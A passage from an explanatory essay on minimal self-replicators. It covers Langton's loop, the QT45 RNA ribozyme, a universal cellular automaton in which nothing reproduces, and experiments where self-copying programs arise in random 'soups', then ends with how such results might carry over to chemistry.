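Langton's loop passes this test with 86 squares, on a grid whose squares have eight possible states. It is a wire bent into a square, with a short arm sticking out. Eight signals travel round the wire. Six of them each lengthen the arm by one square, and the other two together make it turn left. Where the arm joins the loop, every signal splits into two copies. One continues round the loop, and the other runs down the arm and takes effect at the tip. Each trip round the loop therefore builds one side and one corner. After four trips the arm has formed a square and run into itself, and the new loop separates with its own signals inside.

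Langton's loop holds only eight signals and does only one job, so it is far from universal. Later designers made loops of twelve squares and even five. Ibáñez and colleagues made loops that store no description of themselves and copy themselves by inspecting their own bodies. These loops count against Agüera y Arcas's argument that a machine with internal parts needs a tape. But a copier that does less itself relies more on its surroundings. Langton got his loop so small partly by rewriting the grid's rules so that one signal did what had previously taken several.

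Copying RNA takes even less machinery. It relies on base pairing, as copying DNA does, and a finite-state machine is enough for the job.

*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, an RNA enzyme that copies RNA. It is only 45 bases long and joins bases three at a time in partly frozen water at −7 °C. It can make its own complement (the strand that pairs with it) and make itself from that complement. The researchers ran these two reactions separately, and each yielded only about 0.2% in 72 days. To make itself, QT45 also needed a ready-made piece six bases long. It is therefore not yet a self-sustaining replicator, though according to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, another RNA enzyme had already multiplied short RNAs exponentially by copying both strands.

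QT45 also weakens the idea that a working machine can't be its own template. QT45 has to be folded to act as an enzyme and unfolded to be copied. In a tube with many copies, some are folded while others are unfolded, so the same sequence can be both machine and template.

### Copying and open-ended evolution

A defender of the literal view can accept all this and reply that von Neumann wanted to explain evolution, which takes more than copying. WordDisk's *Von Neumann universal constructor* makes this reply and adds that some of the simplest loops have too few forms to evolve much. Langton's loop has the same weakness. If it loses one of its two turning signals, its arm never turns and no new loop forms. Von Neumann's machine can pass on a change and still reproduce.

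This is a good argument that open-ended evolution needs a very general way of making things, but a weaker one that it needs universal computation, since by von Neumann's own account a universal constructor needn't contain a Turing machine. RNA may not even need a constructor. Gianni and colleagues say open-ended evolution requires sequences to vary freely, so they supplied all 64 possible three-base pieces. From that mixture, QT45 made a different RNA enzyme, 33 bases long, which cuts other RNA. The sequences it produced worked at about 19% of the normal initial rate. QT45 only had to copy the template, because a finished strand folds into a working shape by itself.

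Nobody has yet seen QT45 sustain its own replication, let alone evolve without limit. It copies about 94% of bases correctly, and the researchers' model predicts that at this accuracy fewer than 0.5% of its descendants would still work. At 97.4%, which a larger RNA enzyme has reached, about 12% would. RNA shows that a copier can be general without being universal, but it is not yet known whether such a copier could lead to anything as varied as life.

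### A universal system in which nothing reproduces

A universal system does not always allow copying, even though every universal programming language has quines, which are programs that print their own text. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a universal cellular automaton and proves that nothing in it can reproduce, except in trivial ways.

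Their automaton is a single row of squares. Each square holds a tape symbol, and it may also hold a head, which follows the rule table of a universal Turing machine. When a head leaves a square, it marks the square with an arrow showing which way it went. Two further rules keep the heads apart:

- Heads that end up next to each other halt for good.
- A head halts if it is about to enter a square that another head has marked.

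The arrows alone show whether a mark was made by the head now reaching it or by another head. Suppose a head is about to move left into a square whose arrow also points left. The head that made that mark went off to the left, but this head is on the right, so another head must have made it. If the arrow points right, this head made the mark itself on an earlier visit.

A lone head on an unmarked tape reads only the marks it has written, so it can run any program. With several heads, each can move only between its neighbours' starting positions, and none can read what another has written. Cotler and colleagues call them "non-talking heads".

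They count a pattern as reproducing only if it does something over at least two steps and produces more and more copies that do the same. Only heads can change the tape, so every active copy would need its own head, but the number of heads never increases. A single head could repeatedly write out its own rule table, as a quine prints its own code, but there would be no new heads to carry out the rules.

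The lone head could simulate von Neumann's grid, and the machines in the simulation would reproduce, but the actual tape would still have only one head. This avoids the result only if copying within a simulation counts as reproduction. Universality guarantees that kind of copying, which may be enough for someone who agrees with Langton that a simulated organism could be alive. It doesn't guarantee that anything built from the system's own parts can make another of its kind.

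A stronger kind of universality does guarantee that self-reproduction is possible. Cotler and colleagues call an automaton globally universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension across the whole grid at once, with neighbouring blocks representing neighbouring squares. Every part of a simulated machine is then active in its own place, so a self-reproducing machine can exist there too. The Game of Life is globally universal. Nobody knows whether anything can reproduce in Rule 110, a one-row automaton with two states that is universal in the ordinary sense, though Cotler and colleagues conjecture that something can.

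They also write that ordinary universality is "necessary but insufficient" for non-trivial self-replication. They proved that it is insufficient, but it is necessary only because they define their main class of self-replicating systems as universal. Elsewhere they count Langton's loop as a non-trivial replicator and say that it is not universal. Their work therefore doesn't support the claim that copiers must be universal.

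The non-talking heads are an artificial case, with rules designed to prevent copying. Most familiar universal automata are universal in both senses. Even so, proving that a cell's chemistry is universal would not explain how cells reproduce.

### Copiers from random programs

A system may also allow copiers without ever producing any. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for copiers that arise on their own, and this experiment led to most of the recent work.

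They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values did anything, such as move a pointer, copy a byte or repeat a loop. In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and split it back into two. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. The experimenters set no goal and rewarded nothing, though they changed a small fraction of bytes at random.

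Within 16,000 rounds, copiers had taken over in 40% of 1,000 runs. One typical copier was a short loop that copied a byte, moved its two pointers along and repeated. It wrote its copy backwards, but the copy still worked because its instructions were the same in both directions. The loop could do nothing except copy, so it is another example of a program that copies itself without being a universal computer.

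The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole collection of programs, which they called a soup. They compared the compressed size with the size they would expect from the frequencies of single bytes. The two are about equal for random bytes, but a soup full of copies compresses far better. They also labelled each byte with its time and place of origin. A soup began with about eight million labels. In a run without a takeover, the number settled at about three million, whereas a takeover made it drop suddenly and left a few labels dominant. In one run, they traced the first copier to a single program at about round 2,355.

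Their controls tested whether copiers were simply there from the start or came from random mutation:

- In runs of only 128 rounds, copiers took over 3 times in 1,000, so few takeovers came from the starting programs.
- When the researchers planted one working copier, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs, so a new copier often dies out.
- Without any mutation, copiers took over about as often as before. With a fixed pattern of pairings as well, they did so in about half the runs.

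Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

But no copiers arose in SUBLEQ, a universal language with only one instruction. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long. They devised a variant in which a copier could be as short as 25 bytes, but none arose there either, even after billions of program runs. When they planted a copier in either language, its descendants often took over. So both languages allowed copying, but copiers were too rare for one to arise in the soup.

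### How much of it was chance?

In July 2026 a Google team that included Agüera y Arcas re-examined the experiment. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects a copier directly, without waiting for it to take over. The test runs a program next to random bytes, takes whatever the program wrote there, runs that next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations, along several separate lines. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably.

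By this test, a soup produced its first copier after about 2.5 million interactions, or five million programs tested, since each interaction changes two programs. The team then generated programs at random without interaction, either from scratch or by changing about one byte in a hundred each time. The table gives the average number of programs tested before the first copier appeared.

| Choice of random bytes | New programs | One byte in 100 changed |
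|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Values as common as those the soup writes | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half of them instructions | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| Half of them instructions or the number 64 | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can set the two pointers one program's length apart, so that each byte goes to the matching position in the partner. With that choice, random sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup (the paper gives a twenty-fifth, which doesn't match its figures).

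Knierim and colleagues conclude that well-tuned random mutation finds copiers at least as well as interaction does, but this depends heavily on tuning by people who knew the language. Generating new random programs with all byte values equally likely took about six times as long as the soup to find a copier. When the team used the soup's byte frequencies and changed one byte in a hundred, close to the soup's rate, the search took nearly four times as long as the soup. Interaction seems to help, but less than the 2024 paper suggested.

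The earlier controls had missed how many chances a long run provides. If one random program in 29 million is a copier, only about one soup in 220 would contain one at the start, which fits the rarity of early takeovers. But 131,072 programs over 16,000 rounds make about two billion chances. If all of those programs had been new and random, about 70 of them would have been copiers. (The two papers used slightly different versions of the language, so this is a rough comparison.)

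Programs still have to interact to spread, since a program can't overwrite another that it never meets. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether copiers had to be built in stages, from pieces that earlier copying had joined. They cancelled any interaction that would have gone past a set number of stages. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup.

### From programs to chemistry

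Each of these soups began with a list of instructions and an interpreter, which reads and carries out the instructions. The early Earth had neither. Cotler and colleagues point out that the programs copy only a description, while the interpreter serves as von Neumann's constructor. No program has to make its own interpreter, whereas a bacterium makes its own ribosomes.

Another experiment shows how much a copier can depend on its interpreter. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave programs more chances to interact if they could compute a given formula. The first copiers used all 32 bytes of a program for copying, and as they spread, the population could compute fewer formulas. The copiers that replaced them used a single Z80 instruction that copies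 a whole block of memory, which left room for arithmetic. When Cicala and colleagues removed that instruction and closely related ones, the programs evolved a copying loop instead, but it took over much more slowly.

Chemistry would have trouble supplying such an interpreter. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, notes that one instruction in the 2024 language has to find the bracket that matches another, which a simple chemical machine could hardly do. The programs also don't have to obtain energy to run. To show why this matters, he imagines blocks that join in pairs to make either of two mirror-image shapes, each of which is a mould for more of its own kind. If someone adds a few of one shape to a supply of loose blocks, its ability to copy itself doesn't ensure that it takes over. A mould speeds up the breaking of pairs as well as the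 joining, so unless something keeps driving the process, the mixture ends up with equal amounts of both shapes.

Fischbacher also suggests that the details of the language may not matter much, since copiers have appeared in several quite different ones, and that real chemistry may be rich enough to do something similar. The failure with SUBLEQ counts against this, since the choice of language mattered a great deal there. The soups do show that copiers can be easy to find once something is already carrying out instructions, but they can't show how matter first came to do that.

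A more informative experiment would make the interpreter out of the same material as the things it copies. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, suggest that the two may have to evolve together, as genes and the machinery that reads them do in cells. They also ran a small simulation with no instruction set, in which DNA-like strands could only grow, pair up and split. Repeated sequences of six to eight bases became common in many runs, but rarely when strands could only grow at their ends. However, they fixed the pairing rules in advance, and no strand could affect how another was copied. Fischbacher's models of interacting chain molecules could add realistic energy requirements and make every reaction reversible.

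The next step would be to run both of QT45's reactions in one tube, with all 64 three-base pieces and repeated cycles of freezing and thawing. Gianni and colleagues have already used QT45 to copy both strands of another RNA in this way. If they regularly moved a small sample to a tube of fresh ingredients, QT45 would disappear unless it copied itself faster than the transfers diluted it. A second tube, with a version of QT45 that can't act as an enzyme, would show how much copying happens without a working enzyme. A harder test would start with random RNA instead of an enzyme that researchers had selected over 18 rounds. If copiers appeared, persisted and began to evolve, chemists could check whether the molecules did anything more than pair bases and join them.
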